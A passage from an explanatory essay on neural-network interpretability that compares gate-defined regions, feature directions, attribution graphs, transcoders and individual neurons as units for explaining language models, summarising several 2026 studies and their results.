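Another reader objected that every ReLU network manipulates regions, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions can't show that they are a good way to understand what a network has learned. The comparisons with untrained networks partly answer this objection, because the shell and the denser boundaries between classes appeared only after training. The clusters of spline codes would need the same comparison.

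The objector also thought that Black and colleagues had described the feature view too narrowly. People who hold this view look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear step and try to explain how that step turns the first set into the second, so they don't claim that the whole network is linear.

Sharkey replied that directions and regions can both be meaningful. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, scaling the activations by a positive number never crosses a boundary, so each region is a set of directions. In the example, this would happen if h3 had no bias. Its total for the activations (1, 5) scaled by s would then be −4s, which is negative for every positive s.

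Transformers normalise a token's vector before each block processes it, which is another reason to favour directions. Normalisation turns (1, 5) and (0.2, 1) into the same vector, so the difference that flipped the answer above would disappear. Sharkey agreed that this could create a bias towards directions, but pointed out that each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, so an explanation probably has to account for the gates too.

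The more serious difficulty is dividing a region into parts that people can understand separately. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, their sum can represent a duck on a sunny day, and someone who understands both features understands the combination. Regions have no comparable rule for addition. One could look for the gates that sunny photographs share, but these may overlap with the gates for "duck", or the two sets may affect each other. Black and colleagues acknowledge that regions do not yet provide features that people can understand independently, and say they are unsure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

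### Should explanations hold everywhere or only nearby?

In the feature view, a direction has the same meaning everywhere in activation space, whereas a region's affine map applies only inside that region. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. It divides the activations of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of its own. An activation is then approximately a region's centre plus a small shift along that region's directions.

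Shafran and colleagues define these regions by fitting overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the places where activations cluster, not by using gates, so the regions have no sharp edges and no affine maps attached. Their results can support local explanations in general, but not the claim that boundaries between gates mark where meanings change.

One region contained uses of the word "National". Moving the model's activations towards the region's centre made words such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely. One local direction favoured "League" and "Football", and another favoured "Commission" and "Congress". Broader ideas occupied several regions. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Of the 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest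 neighbours, and 20% with all three.

On Gemma, they also tested how well each method could find and change one specific piece of information, using the MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Scores are percentages:

| Information | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Region centres only | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
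| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

For geography, knowing which region the activation is in is enough. For multiple-choice questions, the region centres alone do far worse, so the model stores the information for those questions in shifts within regions. An account built on regions therefore also needs directions to describe those shifts.

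Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts make up 96% of a typical decomposition into regions, measured by size, and 29% of one from a sparse autoencoder. This comparison is less informative than it looks because a decomposition into regions typically has just two parts, while an autoencoder uses many. The tests of interpretability also differed. For the local shifts, people compared the example with its nearest neighbours, and for the autoencoders, a language model checked whether an existing description of each feature fitted the text.

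Anthropic's J-lens shows a different compromise. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce later, by averaging the model's local rates of change over many positions in many texts. Noisy rates at some positions spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into clusters, fit one linear map per cluster and combine the maps into a single map for the layer. In their tests, the combined map revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But combining the maps mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, so the improvement doesn't show that different clusters need different maps.

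### Paths between features

Researchers can also keep the features and trace routes between them, as Anthropic did in 2025 with *attribution graphs*. The method replaces a language model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and runs the model on one prompt. The resulting graph has a node for each active feature and edges weighted by how much one feature contributes to another. A route through the graph resembles an active neuron path, with features in place of neurons.

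To make the contributions add up, the method holds several things fixed at the values they had for that prompt:

- the attention weights;
- the scales used by the normalisation steps;
- the errors, meaning whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, which the method adds back as extra nodes.

Everything between one set of features and the next is then linear. The total that a feature compares with its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges and a constant, like h3's total in the example network.

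An attribution graph therefore explains why an active feature was on by listing what pushed its total up or down. It can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, because the attention weights are part of the starting conditions. It omits features that were off, so, like a list of active neuron paths, it misses blocked paths. Its error nodes have no interpretation. Like Golden's linear maps, the graph describes only one prompt.

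Of these gaps, nuppal tries to fill the one left by attention. In GPT-2, each attention score comes from multiplying a *query*, computed from the current token, by a *key*, computed from the token it might attend to. nuppal trains one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys, each with about 10 to 20 active features per token. Apart from constant terms, the score is then a sum over pairs of features:

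```
score = sum over pairs (i, j) of
        (query feature i) × (key feature j) × (how well their directions match) / 8
```

With 10 to 20 query features and 10 to 20 key features, each attention head has 100 to 400 feature pairs for every two tokens. These pairs can show why a head attended more to one token than another, but including them makes the graph much larger. The query and key features in each pair are also multiplied together, so dividing credit between them is harder than adding up the edges of an ordinary attribution graph.

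### Do neurons have clear meanings after all?

Much of the appeal of features and regions comes from the belief that single neurons mix unrelated jobs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to that belief. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

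In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The new figure also depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

Cammarata also reinterprets the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. This suggests that a design flaw, rather than a shortage of neurons, made the layer hard to interpret. The result also weakens part of the case for regions, since one of Black and colleagues' main examples, a neuron that responds to dogs' noses and metal poles, comes from a late layer of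 InceptionV1.

On this account, much of what still looks like a mixture is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think these inputs were unrelated.

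Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. It seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

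In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's chosen experts to zero on every run, its loss, which measures its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the alternatives were random texts, and choosing between closely related passages would be harder. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

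### How far do the new results reach?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of the replies that appeared within weeks, measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within a model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to understand one token.

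inneratom-ai also found that a router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends similar tokens to one expert, the neurons in that expert have little variety to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used sorts tokens less by what they are, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

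The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results hold for random words, attempts to break a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The question is reasonable because Balogh's lists of words that needed GPT-2's nonlinear layers did not carry over even between two sets of Wikipedia articles.

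Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where every layer has to share the same limited space, but not among the feed-forward neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, directions are the natural unit for explaining what passes between layers, and neurons are the natural unit for explaining what happens inside them.

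### Which unit stays the same from one training run to the next?

If features belong to the model, two transcoders trained on the same layer from different starting points should find the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that the features that recur are often copies of neurons. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron.

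Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up a large share of feature activations in the later layers, often more than half. In the Gemma 3 transcoders, their share in late layers ranged from 57.9% to 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers. A typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, so it behaves like the same neuron with a higher threshold.

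For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many features had a close match in a transcoder from another training run:

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recur at each of these sizes. Of the other features, about 9% recur in the smallest transcoder and about 1% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the model. That conclusion is too strong, because 11,500 of the recurring features in the last row match no neuron. They are a tiny fraction of the dictionary, but there are as many of them as there are neuron features, and something in the model presumably keeps producing them.

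The same study compares the layer and the transcoder as local linear maps, the comparison that matters most for paths. Like the matrix M of a ReLU network, such a map gives the rates at which outputs change with inputs. A transcoder can predict the layer's output well and still have the wrong rates, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the agreement in rates came mostly from the neuron features. In late layers, keeping only the layer's strongest neurons matched its rates at least as well as the full transcoder did. A route through features that match no neuron may therefore describe how the transcoder computes an output that the model computes differently.

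Transcoders keep some advantages over neurons. They reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than a small set of neurons does. The neurons preserved the model's predictions better, but only after the researchers trained a linear correction for them, partly on that same measure. Transcoder features also represent more specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, and checked whether each activated most strongly on the phrase. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron did so for almost none. Neurons had clear meanings mainly when they were strongly active, and their weaker activations were more mixed than those of features.

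### What would clear neurons mean for paths?

If a neuron has one main function, people can read its gate as a step in the computation. A rule such as "whenever these neurons are on, the answer is X" would then be something a person could understand as well as something a solver could check. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues traced routes through raw neurons with the methods that others use for transcoder features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, these routes were as sparse and faithful as routes through features in some settings.

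The gates would need a new definition, however. Many modern models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two totals, g and u, once the gate is well open. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat such a neuron as two features, one for each sign. A little algebra shows why:

```
g·u = ( (u + g)² − (u − g)² ) / 4
```

The product is strongly positive when u + g is large and strongly negative when u − g is large in magnitude, so each sign corresponds to its own direction in the input. A neuron then counts as on only if it is among the 50 or so strongest in its layer. This gives a language model something like an activation pattern, with an entry for each neuron and sign.

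In this pattern, unlike a ReLU network's, a neuron's state depends on how active its neighbours are, and the pattern does not determine an affine map. Its advantage is that it leaves out weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret and usually matter least. Satkiewicz's soft gates also discount neurons that are barely on. However, a strict cutoff could miss GPT-2's consensus neurons, which are only weakly on most of the time, even though their combined states track what the last layer does.

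Even if people could read every neuron, there would still be many paths. Three layers with 50 active neurons each contain 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 neuron paths, and the contributions along them can still cancel. A person would read only a small selection, so choosing and testing paths would pose the same problems as in image classifiers.

A unit may also be worth using before anyone has a complete account of the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a fixed vector that the model adds when the context opens its gate. In its experiments, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's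 team had shifted away from decomposing models completely and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Such research can use features, neurons and regions side by side.

The evidence favours explaining a particular decision by labelling each step with what it represents, whether the labels belong to features or to neurons, and using the gates to specify when each step applies. The labels are needed because a spline code identifies a region, but a person can't tell from the code alone what the inputs in that region have in common. Without the gates, a list of active features shows what was present but not what would have changed the result.

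The gates that stayed closed are the hardest to explain. Listing the contributions to a single gate's total explains why it stayed closed. For h3 at (4, 5), the list shows that h2 kept it off. But in the largest Gemma 3 model, a token needs 286,000 neurons, which leaves about a million others. Most of these are irrelevant to the answer, and neither the path view nor the feature view yet offers an efficient way to find the few that would have changed it.
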